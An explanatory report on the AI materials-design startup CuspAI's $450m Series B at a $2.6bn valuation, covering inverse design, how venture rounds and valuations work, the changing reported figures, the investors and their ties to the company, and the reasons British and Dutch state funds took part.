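# CuspAI's $450m funding round at a $2.6bn valuation

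## What is CuspAI, and how does a venture funding round work?

CuspAI is a British company that uses artificial intelligence to design new materials. On 20 July 2026 it announced that it had raised $450m in a Series B, the second of the large share sales that young companies usually use to fund their growth. Two American venture capital firms, Kleiner Perkins and NEA (New Enterprise Associates), co-led the round at a valuation of $2.6bn. The figures appear in Reuters' *UK government, Bezos back CuspAI's $450 million round*, published the same day, and in *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI’s US$450 Million Series B* (2026) by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that acted for the two lead investors. Jeff Bezos's investment office and the British and Dutch states also invested.

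### The company and its founders

Chad Edwards and Max Welling founded CuspAI in 2024. Its headquarters are in Cambridge, and in its first year it also set up a base in Amsterdam, in a building owned by the University of Amsterdam, according to the university's *Pitch from new tenant CuspAI in LAB42* (2024). The company was then looking for materials that capture carbon dioxide from the air or from chimneys, and has since widened its search to include materials for water treatment, batteries and computer chips. It had about 30 staff in September 2025, according to Kahn's *AI for chemistry startup CuspAI raises $100 million* (2025). By July 2026 CuspAI also listed operations in London, Berlin, Tokyo, Singapore and the United States, in a description of itself that the Henry Royce Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for advanced materials, reprinted.

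Edwards, the chief executive, is a chemist from South Wales who has spent much of his career selling other scientists' work. He was the first commercial hire at Cambridge Quantum Computing, which made software for quantum computers. His job there was "to figure out how the hell we make money from this thing", he recalls in *Material Revolution* (2026), a portrait by Northzone, one of CuspAI's investors. Cambridge Quantum grew from 14 employees to more than 550 before it merged with a division of Honeywell to form Quantinuum, according to Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's venture fund for domestic AI companies. Edwards worked on partnerships at Quantinuum until he left to start CuspAI.

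Welling, the chief technology officer, is a professor of machine learning at the University of Amsterdam. He trained as a physicist and held senior research posts at Qualcomm and Microsoft. He told Kahn (2025), in *Startup aiming to build AI models for chemistry adds two AI ‘godfathers’*, that he had found too much bureaucracy, or "viscosity", in large companies. Among researchers he is best known for inventing the variational autoencoder, a neural network with two halves, with Durk Kingma. The first half learns to compress each example, such as a photograph or a molecule, into a short list of numbers, and the second half learns to rebuild the example from that list. After training, a researcher can pick new numbers and run only the second half to get a new example that resembles the old ones without copying any of them. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave Kingma and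 Welling its first test-of-time award in 2024, according to AMLab, their group in Amsterdam.

CuspAI's chief scientific officer, Aron Walsh, made his name in materials science, unlike either founder. Walsh, a professor at Imperial College London, took the post in January 2026, according to the university's *Imperial expert leads science at £2 billion AI materials company CuspAI*.

Press coverage of CuspAI often focuses on two of its advisers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, was chief AI scientist at Meta when he joined the board. In *CuspAI*, Kleiner Perkins's statement on its investment, Coyne (2026) argues that their presence "says plenty about how the field views what they're building".

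Hinton's and LeCun's advisory roles are not evidence that CuspAI's materials work, which has to be tested in the laboratory. An adviser lends a name and some time, often in return for shares. Both men also had existing ties, since Welling did postdoctoral research under Hinton, and LeCun's employer was already CuspAI's partner in a carbon capture project. Some of the less famous advisers may matter more to the business, because they can introduce it to customers and advise it on which problems are worth solving. Kristin Persson of Berkeley leads the Materials Project, a large public collection of data on the properties of inorganic materials. Martin van den Brink was president and chief technology officer of ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Abhi Talwalkar sits on the board of the chip designer AMD, whose venture arm joined the Series B.

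### Inverse design

A water company that wants to remove PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals that break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals", needs a solid that traps them as the water flows past. Traditionally, a chemist picks a promising material, makes it, puts it in contaminated water and measures how much PFAS it takes up. If it takes up too little, the chemist makes another. Experience and theory narrow the choice, but the chemist finds out how well a material works only after making it.

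Inverse design instead starts with what the solid has to do. The chemist lists the requirements, which here are to hold on to PFAS, leave harmless salts in the water, and stay intact for years. Software then works back from that list to structures that might meet them. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026), a review of the field, defines inverse design in much the same way.

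The difference is easy to put in symbols, and *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) does so. Let C stand for a material's chemical composition, R for the positions of its atoms and P for its properties. Ordinary theory and simulation deal with the forward problem:

f: (C, R) → P

Given the atoms and their arrangement, work out how the material behaves. Inverse design needs a route in the opposite direction:

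f⁻¹: P → (C, R)

Under given conditions, an arrangement of atoms has one set of properties, but a desired set of properties may belong to thousands of arrangements, or to none that can exist. There is usually no single answer to compute, so the software samples structures from a probability distribution, p(C, R | P), that favours those likely to have the desired properties. Image generators work on the same principle, with a written prompt in place of P and a picture in place of the structure. Edwards has said that this comparison gave him the idea for the company.

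A compromise between the two approaches is to compute the properties of compounds that chemists have already catalogued and pick the best. This can save a lot of laboratory work, but it can only find materials that are in the catalogue. According to *Physics-Informed and Knowledge-Driven Generative AI for Autonomous Discovery* (2026), generative models can construct crystal structures that are not in any existing database. They may also avoid a problem with older simulation methods, which move atoms a little at a time and can run for a long time without crossing the energy barriers that often separate very different arrangements. *A Practitioner's Guide* says that a generative model should "in principle" be able to propose a structure on the other side of a barrier directly.

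Researchers use variational autoencoders, among other models, for this purpose, so Welling's earlier work is directly relevant to the company's work. CuspAI wants to build a model that takes a description in plain English and returns a recipe. In March 2025 it did not have one. It was using a collection of models, each of which optimised a different aspect of a material, and was building a software agent to coordinate them. Its current agent, MIRA, covers the steps from proposing a structure to planning its tests.

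Such a system produces candidates, which are proposed materials that nobody has yet shown to work in their intended use. Someone still has to simulate each candidate, make it and test it in dirty water. Making it can be the hardest part. In 2023 Google DeepMind published 380,000 structures that its GNoME model had predicted to be stable, and Kahn notes that some chemists criticised such efforts for producing materials too difficult or expensive to manufacture in bulk. CuspAI says that its models take manufacture into account from the start. If that is right, inverse design saves time by sending fewer and better candidates to the laboratory, where they still have to be tested.

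### How a round works

A company like this spends money for years before it earns much. Welling said in 2025 that CuspAI plans to keep part of the rights to each material it helps design and to collect licence fees and royalties once a partner sells the material. Those sales may be years away, and until then the company has little to offer a bank as collateral for a loan. So it sells shares, mostly to venture capital firms, which invest in young private companies hoping that a few will become very valuable.

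A startup raises venture funding in rounds. A small seed round usually comes first, followed by Series A and Series B, the first and second large rounds. The letters don't indicate a fixed size. CuspAI raised its seed money in 2024 and its Series A in 2025.

A round starts with a pitch, in which the founders tell investors what they are building, what they have achieved so far and how much they want to raise. Interested investors then check what they can of the technology, contracts, accounts and people.

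If an investor wants to go ahead and is willing to set a price, it offers a term sheet. This outline of the deal, often only a few pages long, sets out the amount, the valuation and the rights that come with the new shares, such as a seat on the board. Most of it does not bind either side until they sign the final contracts. The usual exceptions are a promise of confidentiality and a promise by the founders not to seek a better offer for some weeks.

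The lead investor negotiates the price and terms of a round and usually invests one of the largest amounts. Some rounds have co-leads, who share this role. Once the terms are settled, other investors can join, normally at the same price, and they often rely on the lead's vetting of the company as well as their own. Latham & Watkins name 17 investors in CuspAI's Series B, two of them leads, but the list doesn't show that all 17 independently valued the company at $2.6bn.

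Investors who follow a lead can have quite different reasons for investing. A family office, such as Jeff Bezos's Bezos Expeditions, is a private firm that invests one family's wealth. It has no outside clients waiting for their money back, so it can be patient. A strategic investor is a company that invests partly because it may buy from, sell to or work with the firm it backs. The carmaker Hyundai, for example, invested in CuspAI's Series A and, as Kahn reported, announced a partnership on energy materials at the same time. Such an investor might accept a price that a purely financial one would refuse, because it also gets an early look at the technology.

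The last step is closing, when lawyers turn the term sheet into binding contracts, the parties sign, the investors pay and the company issues the shares. Until then almost anything can change, including the size of the round and the investors involved. For example, Dina (2026), in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*, recalls that in June, before CuspAI's round had closed, Bezos's family office was reported to be leading it.

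### What a valuation means

Take a firm with 800,000 shares. It agrees with an investor that each share is worth $100, which makes the firm worth $80m. This is the pre-money valuation, the value before the new money arrives. The firm then issues 200,000 new shares and sells them to the investor for $20m. There are now a million shares at $100 each, and the post-money valuation is $100m:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

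newcomers' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation = $20m ÷ $100m = 20%

The earlier owners' share of the firm has fallen from 100% to 80%, but the firm has $20m more in the bank. A headline may refer to either valuation, and a reader who mistook the $80m for the post-money figure would conclude that the investor had bought a quarter of the firm.

Neither Reuters nor Latham says whether CuspAI's $2.6bn valuation is pre-money or post-money. Assuming all of the $450m went on new shares, investors in this round bought about 17% of the company if the figure is post-money. If it is pre-money, the company was worth $3.05bn after the deal and they bought just under 15%. Either way, the valuation comes from applying the share price they paid for less than a fifth of the company to all of it.

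A company on the stock market is valued the same way, by multiplying the latest share price by the number of shares. But that price comes from constant trading among many people, and anyone who thinks it is too high can sell or bet against it. In a private round, the founders and the investors they chose to talk to set the price in one negotiation. Investors who think the price is too high stay out and don't affect it, so it tends to reflect the views of the optimists.

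The shares also often carry different rights. Venture investors usually ask for preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the other owners receive anything. Suppose the firm in the example does badly and a buyer takes it over for $30m. If all shares were equal, the investor would receive 20% of that, or $6m, but with an ordinary preference it receives its full $20m and everyone else divides the remaining $10m. This protection makes a preferred share worth more than one without it, but the headline valuation is calculated as if all shares were worth the same.

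The valuation still has some meaning, because Kleiner Perkins and NEA had the chance to look inside the company and backed their estimate with money. But it remains an estimate on terms that outsiders cannot see, and a private company need not disclose even the price. When CuspAI raised its Series A, Kahn got the valuation from a single unnamed source, and the company declined to comment.

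## Who invested, and how did $400m become $450m?

Between April and July 2026, the reported size of CuspAI's Series B rose from at least $200m to about $400m, and then to the $450m the company confirmed. In June, one news site reported that Jeff Bezos's family office was leading the round, but Kleiner Perkins and NEA led the final deal.

### The figures from April to July

CuspAI raised $100m at a valuation of $520m in its Series A in September 2025. That December, Kleinman (2025) reported in *Cambridge 'materials science' start-up CuspAI nears $1bn valuation* that the company was close to raising tens of millions of pounds more. This was an extension, in which a company sells more shares as part of a round that has already closed. City sources expected some of the money to come from NEA and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company.

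Sun first reported the next round on 21 April 2026, writing for Bloomberg in *Temasek-backed CuspAI set to boost value above US$1 bil* that CuspAI was in talks to raise at least $200m. Nobody had signed a term sheet, but one source said any deal would value the company at well above $1bn. Sun's sources put its value after the extension at close to $800m, and one said the extension had followed commercial contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

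CuspAI's total funding gives a rough size for the extension. The company's home page, *Join the materials discovery revolution*, puts the total at over $650m, while Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* puts it at more than $670m. The Series A and Series B account for $550m, and the 2024 seed funding for another $30m, according to Business Weekly's *$100m investment would make CuspAI Cambridge's richest ever startup*. That leaves roughly $70m to $90m, most of which probably came from the extension.

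On 17 June the Financial Times reported that CuspAI was raising about $400m at a valuation of $2.6bn. According to *Jeff Bezos is backing a two-year-old Cambridge AI lab*, The Next Web's account of the FT story, investors had signed term sheets but the deal had not closed, and CuspAI declined to comment. The company confirmed the round almost five weeks later.

| | 21 April | 17 June | 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
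| Origin | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg | Financial Times | CuspAI |
| Amount | At least $200m | About $400m | $450m |
| Valuation | Well above $1bn | $2.6bn | $2.6bn |
| Stage | Talks, no term sheet | Term sheets signed, deal not closed | Round announced |
| Lead | None named | Bezos Expeditions with Kleiner Perkins in one retelling, none in others | Kleiner Perkins and NEA |
| Investors named | None | Kleiner Perkins and Bezos Expeditions | 18, including both of these |

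Coulter (2026), in *CuspAI lands $450m round to accelerate AI materials discovery*, treats the July announcement as confirmation of what the Financial Times had reported. The announcement did confirm the valuation, but the amount had risen from $400m to $450m, and the round had a co-lead that the June retellings did not mention.

Neither the co-leads nor the two European state funds explained the extra $50m when they announced their investments, and Reuters, Coulter and Tech.eu do not explain it in their reports. CuspAI may well have agreed to sell a few more shares to investors who asked late, as companies often do in popular rounds. The June figure of "about $400m" was a round number for a deal that was still open, and it may also have covered only the money that investors had promised by then.

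If the $2.6bn figure in June was a post-money valuation for a $400m round, CuspAI was worth $2.2bn before the investment. Selling another $50m of shares at the same price would have raised the post-money valuation to $2.65bn, but the published figure stayed at $2.6bn. This arithmetic leaves three plausible explanations. CuspAI may have rounded the figure down, the company and its investors may have cut the share price by about 2% to keep the valuation at $2.6bn, or $2.6bn may have been a pre-money valuation all along, which the extra money would not have changed.

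The investors first named in July, such as AMD's venture arm and the British government, may not account for the increase. The two participants named in June were not presented as a full list, so others may have been in the deal from the start. NEA, for example, was also first named in July, but it co-led the round and had probably been negotiating the price for some time.

The growth between April and June was much larger than the last $50m, and it is also unexplained. The April report was not wrong, since "at least $200m" and "well above $1bn" were both minimums. Sun's sources may just have been speaking early in the talks.

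### Who led

The Next Web wrote in June that Bezos Expeditions was leading the round alongside Kleiner Perkins. Two other outlets that retold the Financial Times story named both firms but did not say they were leading it. *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round* (Deutscher, 2026) placed them "among the participants", and BusinessCloud wrote that the round "includes" them.

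Kleiner Perkins and NEA co-led the finished deal. Both describe themselves as co-leads, and their lawyers, Latham & Watkins, name the same two. It is unclear whether Bezos's office, Bezos Expeditions, was ever going to lead. Of the three retellings of the Financial Times story, only The Next Web's says that it was. It would be odd for the other two to omit this if the Financial Times had reported it, since it would have been the most striking fact in the story. The Next Web probably mistook a famous participant for the lead. But investors can change roles between a term sheet and closing, so Bezos Expeditions may have started as a lead and ended as a follower.

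The Next Web also counted the round as one of "two nine-figure Bezos moves" within a week, the other being Prometheus, Bezos's own company. Taken literally, this means that his office, Bezos Expeditions, put at least $100m into CuspAI. The whole round was that large, but nobody has published Bezos's share of it. In July, Tech.eu described the office's role as "significant participation", in quotation marks, and UKTN's *CuspAI raises £334m and launches AI Materials Foundry* (2026) used the same two words without them, so the wording probably came from CuspAI. It suggests that Bezos Expeditions invested more than most of the other non-lead investors, but gives no figure.

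It would not be unusual for Bezos's office to join a round led by another investor. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) reports that earlier in June the office had joined a $400m round led by Radical Ventures for Generalist AI, a robotics startup. The Next Web also lists smaller investments by the office in Anthropic, Perplexity and the robot maker Figure AI.

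As far as anyone outside the deal can tell, Kleiner Perkins and NEA agreed the $2.6bn valuation with CuspAI, and Bezos's office accepted it. A reader of The Next Web's story would have concluded that Bezos had helped to set it, because the lead investor negotiates the price.

NEA, however, was already a shareholder, having led the Series A with Temasek. An existing shareholder wants to pay little for new shares, but a high price raises the paper value of those it already owns and so improves the results it can show its own backers. Kleiner Perkins had no reported stake in CuspAI before July, so it had good reason to bargain the price down. Its agreement is therefore better evidence for the valuation than NEA's.

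### The investors

Latham & Watkins list 17 investors. Coulter, UKTN and Vestbee add an eighteenth, the venture capitalist John Doerr. The law firm may have left him out because he invested as an individual.

The last column of the table lists ties to CuspAI other than shares. Several involve the AI Materials Foundry, a network of companies, laboratories and data owners that CuspAI launched on the day it confirmed the round. A dash means no such tie appears in the accounts of the round.

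| Investor | Type | New or returning | Other known tie to CuspAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiner Perkins (co-lead) | US venture capital firm | New | — |
| NEA (co-lead) | US venture capital firm | Returning; co-led the Series A | — |
| Bezos Expeditions | Family office of Jeff Bezos | New | Bezos runs Prometheus, a possible competitor |
| Glade Brook Capital Partners | US investment firm | New | — |
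| Lux Capital | US venture capital firm | New | — |
| AMD Ventures | Venture arm of the chip designer AMD | New | AMD is a Foundry partner, and one of its directors advises CuspAI |
| Tru Arrow Partners | US investment firm | New | — |
| StepStone | US investment firm | New | — |
| Sovereign AI | British state venture fund | New | — |
| Invest-NL | Dutch state investment company | New | — |
| John Doerr | Individual | New | Long a partner at Kleiner Perkins |
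| Temasek | Singaporean state investment company | Returning; co-led the Series A | A Singaporean state research agency works with CuspAI |
| Basis Set Ventures | US venture capital firm | Returning; early investor | — |
| Giant Ventures | British venture capital firm | Returning | — |
| Touring Capital | US venture capital firm | Returning | — |
| Prosus | Dutch-listed technology investor | Returning | — |
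| Phoenix Court | British venture capital group | Returning; its fund LocalGlobe invested earlier | — |
| Northzone | European venture capital firm | Returning | — |

Eight of the 18 investors had already invested in CuspAI, and the other ten are new. Three belong to governments, including Temasek, which Singapore's government owns. The Reuters and Tech.eu headlines mentioned only the British one, which invested partly for reasons of industrial policy. Some of the new investors already knew each other. Doerr led Kleiner Perkins's investment in Amazon in 1996, so he, his old firm and Bezos have known one another for thirty years, and their decisions to invest are not three independent opinions of CuspAI.

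Some earlier backers are not listed as Series B investors. They include Nvidia's venture arm NVentures, Samsung Ventures and Hyundai Motor Group, which all took part in the Series A, according to Mishcon de Reya (2025), the law firm that acted for CuspAI in that round. Hoxton Ventures and Lightspeed, which invested early, are also missing. CuspAI still names Nvidia's arm, Samsung and Hyundai as investors, but in a sentence that covers all its rounds, so a reader could easily conclude that they contributed to the $450m.

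Their absence does not prove they turned the round down. The published list may be incomplete, and corporate venture arms often invest once and leave later, larger rounds to financial firms. Still, these three companies had worked with CuspAI for most of a year, so a second investment from any of them would have been a good sign, and there is no public record of one.

None of the published lists shows how much any investor put in. If all 18 had invested equally, each would have put in $25m, but the leads usually invest the most. Sovereign AI's own announcement gives no amount, but Tech.eu reports that the fund normally invests between £5m and £10m in a company. If it did so here, it supplied between 1.5% and 3% of the money, although the Reuters headline named it alongside Bezos.

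Invest-NL (2026) did not disclose the size of its investment in CuspAI either. It has done so for another company. In February it said it was putting €20m into a round of more than €200m for the Dutch chip company Axelera AI (*Large funding round for AI semiconductor company Axelera AI*, 2026).

### The co-leads' reasons

Both co-leads published a statement on why they invested. Coyne of Kleiner Perkins stresses CuspAI's claim that its candidates can be manufactured. Coyne calls this the hard part and argues that it "turns a clever model into a real product".

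Coyne's main evidence is a project with Kemira, a Finnish company that sells water-treatment chemicals. CuspAI searched for materials that remove PFAS and narrowed roughly 300 trillion possible structures to 20 candidates in months instead of years. Coyne presents this as proof that the system is "already working in the field", but the 20 candidates are only now going into development, and none is treating water yet.

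In *From Algorithms to Atoms, Part II*, Tretikov, Chopin and colleagues (2026) say NEA backed CuspAI in 2025 for its team, data, model quality and early partnerships. Part of their case for investing again is the company's progress with customers since then, with Kemira again the leading example. They describe the Series B as one of NEA's "highest-conviction follow-on investments", meaning further purchases of shares in companies it already backs.

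They also make two arguments that Coyne omits or mentions only briefly. The first is that CuspAI trains its models on what Tretikov and colleagues call the largest curated collections of experimental data on materials, and they expect its lead over competitors to widen as partners send back results. The second is that the company is "capex-light", meaning it spends relatively little on buildings and equipment because it relies on other organisations' laboratories to make and test its candidates. This appeals to investors because less of their money goes into equipment that the company would have to sell at a loss if it got into trouble. But CuspAI has to compete with other work for time in those laboratories.

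These reasons are sensible, but they offer less evidence than the size of the investment might suggest. Both statements rely on one customer project. NEA's statement also names ASML and Hyundai as partners but reports no results from them, and neither co-lead gives CuspAI's revenue, the value of its contracts or a forecast. The co-leads will have seen such figures before they invested, and the figures may be good. But both now own shares that will be easier to sell at a profit if other people think well of CuspAI, so they are unlikely to publish any doubts.

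### Investors who are also partners

*CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*, North American Clean Energy's reprint of the Foundry's launch announcement, lists 31 companies as founding partners, as well as 15 members of a laboratory network and three data owners. Four of the 31 have also invested in CuspAI: AMD in the Series B, and Nvidia, Samsung and Hyundai in the Series A.

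There are other ties besides the names that appear on both lists. Nvidia provides computing for the Foundry, and its engineers helped CuspAI build kUPS, an open-source program for simulating molecules. Abhi Talwalkar, the AMD director who joined CuspAI's advisory board in July, also chairs Lam Research, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment and another founding partner. Singapore invests in CuspAI through Temasek, and its public research agency, A*STAR, has signed a multi-year partnership with the company to work on chips, carbon capture and electronics.

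Such ties arguably show real demand. A venture capitalist can study the market for a new battery material, but Hyundai knows what the material would have to do, what it could cost and how long its own chemists have been looking for it. It can also give CuspAI a problem and assess the results. A company with that knowledge can base its investment on a technical judgement that few financial investors could make themselves. Deutscher says Hyundai is a customer as well as a shareholder. Hyundai's head of strategy, Heung-Soo Kim, writes on CuspAI's website that the two companies have been "working closely" on basic problems in materials science.

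Most of the founding partners have no reported stake in CuspAI. These 27 companies include 3M, Fujifilm, Merck and Applied Materials, and some of them compete with each other. A startup could perhaps persuade a few of its shareholders to sign up as partners, but it would be harder to persuade 27 companies that own no shares.

A company that both owns part of a startup and buys from it has two reasons to place an order, to get the product and to raise the value of its shares. Suppose a chipmaker buys $20m of CuspAI's shares and later orders $5m of research. The order counts as revenue, so the next investor may value CuspAI more highly, which would also raise the value of the chipmaker's shares. Outsiders could not tell from the accounts how much the chipmaker wanted the research itself.

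Money can also flow from CuspAI to its investors. A startup that trains large models needs a lot of computing power, and Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that provide it. If CuspAI spends part of its funding on their products, some of what they invested comes back to them as sales. The Foundry announcement does not give the terms on which Nvidia supplies its computing, and CuspAI has not published a breakdown of its sales or spending that would show how much money passes between it and its corporate shareholders. Such arrangements are common in the AI industry and are not improper, but they make an investment by a chip company weaker evidence of demand for new materials than one by a battery maker, for example.

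The sums may also be small for these companies. A few million dollars is a modest price for Samsung to pay for an early look at CuspAI's technology, even if it thought the company would probably fail. AMD might have wanted the same early look, or might not have wanted to leave the field to Nvidia, its main competitor in AI chips. Either company could have invested for these reasons without much faith in the 20 candidates for Kemira.

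Membership of the Foundry is weak evidence that a company is a customer. The announcement mentions no fee or minimum order, and members receive, among other things, instruction in how to use AI for research. The differences between the partners' comments on CuspAI's website are probably informative. Kemira and Hyundai describe work they have already done with the company, while Applied Materials and Fujifilm "look forward" to working with it, and the memory-chip maker Kioxia writes about what it hopes the initiative will bring. ASML, one of the customers Deutscher names, is not on the list of founding partners, so a company can be a customer without being a founding partner.

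The ties suggest that large companies think CuspAI is worth watching, and that a few have given it real problems to work on. They don't show how much anyone would pay for the answers. The contracts worth tens of millions of dollars that Sun's source described are better evidence of that, but the source did not name the customers, and some of them may be shareholders. Kemira has no reported stake in CuspAI, so if it pays for a second project after testing the 20 candidates, that will be better evidence of demand than AMD's investment.

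## Why did the British and Dutch governments take part?

Both governments want some of CuspAI's research and jobs to stay in their countries. Britain invested through Sovereign AI and the Netherlands through Invest-NL, a state investment company. Neither has disclosed how much it paid. The British stake is probably too small to give ministers any control, so the investment is justified mainly if practical help and goodwill can keep a startup in the country.

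### How Sovereign AI works

The British government launched Sovereign AI in April 2026 as a £500m fund that would operate like a venture capital firm. Britain's existing state-owned development bank, the British Business Bank, typically invests in private funds, which then choose the companies. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that Sovereign AI chooses companies itself. The fund buys shares alongside private investors on commercial terms, usually while a company is young, and typically pays between £1m and £10m.

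The fund has grown since it invested in CuspAI. In July, Sovereign AI's job advertisement *Founder's Associate* put its backing at "up to £500 million", but by early December Sovereign AI gave its size as more than £600m. The October Budget probably explains the change, although official accounts of the increase differ. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put it at £60m, as did Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), a news report published on Budget day. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) put it at £140m, the only one of the two figures that would take a £500m fund past £600m.

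Sovereign AI also offers things that private investors can't. A startup can apply for up to a million hours of processor time on national supercomputers, roughly what 114 chips provide running nonstop for a year. The fund also pays for up to ten visas per company and promises a decision on each within one working day. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, puts the cost of a visa at between £3,000 and £14,000, so ten would save a company at most £140,000. A company that has just raised $450m benefits more from the fast visa decisions than from the savings.

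Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* adds two more programmes. One provides up to £100m for government contracts with AI startups, and the other funds datasets and automated laboratories. The second is closer to CuspAI's needs, since the company depends on other organisations' laboratories.

Professional investors run the fund. James Wise, a partner at the venture firm Balderton Capital, chairs it. Suzanne Ashman is managing partner, and Joséphine Kant, who previously worked at Google and the startup accelerator Y Combinator, is an investment partner. Spokesman Michael Gaffney says in EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) that this team makes the investments after assessing each company's technical merit, commercial potential and relevance to British priorities.

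The fund has an investment committee and what Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) calls "delegated authority". This normally means officials can approve spending up to a limit without asking a minister. The fund invests through British Technology Investments, a company the science department already owned. The company's board reviews the fund's performance and a separate strategy board oversees the whole programme, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. Sovereign AI did not say in its announcement who approved the investment in CuspAI.

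CuspAI was the fund's fourth equity investment. The first was Callosum, a Cambridge University spinout that works on AI infrastructure. The second was Ineffable Intelligence, where David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, is building software that learns from its own experience. The third was Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Six other startups had received computing time without selling the fund any shares: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. In some of these cases the fund obtained a right of first refusal on a future investment. Mishcon de Reya's *Sovereign AI Fund* counts five such deals.

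### Britain's reasons and its likely stake

Sovereign AI gives two main reasons for backing CuspAI. The first is that new materials could improve a range of industries, from batteries and chips to water treatment. The second is to help companies like CuspAI grow in Britain and make being there an advantage for them, which Kant says is the fund's job.

CuspAI also fits the fund's published priorities. Scientific discovery is one of the fund's six sectors, and materials design is the first example it lists under that sector. Sovereign AI argues that companies whose tools scientists use every day gain lasting influence over how discoveries are made and sold. If CuspAI's software became a standard tool for chemists, Britain would want the company to be British.

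The fund does not comment on the size of individual investments because it considers this commercially sensitive, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. Its announcement about CuspAI does not mention computing time. When the fund gave the chemistry startup Potential Sciences both money and computing time in November, the Cabinet Office put both in its headline, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). CuspAI may therefore have received only money, but this omission is weak evidence, and the company could have applied for computing time later.

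The fund's usual range gives an idea of the scale. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it paid the full £10m, or about 3% of the £330m round. At a valuation of about £1.9bn, that would have bought:

£10m ÷ £1.9bn ≈ 0.5% of the company

The fund invested £10m, or 2% of its original £500m. If CuspAI's share price rose tenfold, the stake would be worth £100m, enough to cover the loss of ten other investments of the same size.

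A shareholder with 0.5% cannot decide a vote. Under British company law, a shareholder needs more than 25% of the votes to block a special resolution, such as a change to the company's constitution. Such a small shareholder also couldn't normally stop a sale, because venture contracts usually contain a drag-along clause, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders force the rest to sell with them. An investor can negotiate extra rights, such as a board seat or a promise to keep the headquarters in Britain, but Sovereign AI has announced none for CuspAI.

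The stake can give the government closer contact with the company. A shareholder usually hears about a company's plans earlier than an outsider, and the founders have a reason to call the fund before they decide to build a laboratory in another country. Officials could then offer visas, contracts or an introduction to a regulator. This help is useful, but the government could have provided it without buying shares, since the six startups with computing time deal with the same officials.

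### The Dutch and Singaporean stakes

Invest-NL is more specific about its aims than Sovereign AI. It says its money supports the growth of CuspAI's Dutch operations, including the team in Amsterdam. It describes this "anchoring" as an important part of the investment, because it wants the knowledge, talent and eventual uses of scientific AI to stay closely connected to the Netherlands. Liz Duijves, a senior investment manager at Invest-NL, also hopes to link CuspAI with Dutch research institutions and industry.

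CuspAI has its headquarters in Cambridge but also has strong ties to the Netherlands. Welling's former students and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam are an obvious source of recruits. If CuspAI moved its research to Cambridge or California, the Dutch would lose expertise that took a university group years to build. Welling says Invest-NL's involvement will help the company expand in the Netherlands, but neither the company nor Invest-NL has published a binding commitment on jobs or research spending.

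The British and Dutch aims conflict to some extent. Each researcher CuspAI hires in Amsterdam is one fewer for Cambridge, and each government would presumably like the next laboratory. But they share an interest in keeping the company from gradually moving to the United States, where both of the round's co-leads are based. Investing in the same round lets each government press its case without asking CuspAI to choose between them.

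The third state investor, Singapore's Temasek, invests worldwide mainly for profit and had already been a shareholder for ten months when CuspAI announced the Series B. Its decision to invest again is therefore better evidence about CuspAI's business than the two European investments, which were also motivated by industrial policy.

### Should public money have gone into this round?

Sovereign AI bases its case on a long-standing British complaint that the country's good AI companies, such as DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, have too often had to raise money abroad, and that ownership and jobs have tended to follow. The fund hopes that investing early will help companies establish themselves in Britain and attract the private capital to stay. Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* records a minister saying in a parliamentary debate that the fund focuses on areas where Britain could realistically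 gain an advantage and so depend less on other countries.

CuspAI doesn't fit this policy well. By July it had 16 other institutional investors and John Doerr, and the round had grown by $50m since June. Without Sovereign AI, the company could almost certainly have found another £10m. Travers Smith argue that Britain has never been short of seed money, and that domestic capital is scarce at the growth stage, which the fund "does not obviously fix". In this round, two American firms negotiated the price and the British state bought a small share on the terms they had agreed. Travers Smith contrast the fund with the European Union's planned €5bn Scaleup Europe Fund, which is meant to lead rounds and invest €100m or more at a time.

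The fund has joined other rounds of this kind. In November it invested in the chip designer Fractile, which was raising more than £500m at a valuation of over £5bn, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A £10m investment would have bought less than 0.2% of the company. The British Business Bank also invested in Fractile, which partly answers the complaint about growth capital, but the bank is not among CuspAI's listed investors.

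One argument for the CuspAI investment is that taxpayers deserve a share of the gains when a company benefits from British universities and public research. Travers Smith connect the fund with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who has argued that governments should keep equity in the young companies they support, so that a few big successes pay for the failures. Gaffney says the fund aims to make a return for the Treasury "and it will", but admits that some of its companies may fail. The argument for public equity is reasonable, but it works best when the state invests early and cheaply. The fund bought into CuspAI at a $2.6bn valuation, five times that of ten months earlier, so Series A investors had already made much of the easy profit.

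Public backing may also act as a signal to other investors. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) reports that at the fund's launch Wise promised to introduce founders to "the best investors in the world" when they raised larger rounds. That could matter a great deal to an unknown startup, but the fund may have gained more credibility from CuspAI than it gave. CuspAI already had NEA and Temasek as shareholders, and Kleiner Perkins was reported to be in the deal a month before the British government's part in it became public.

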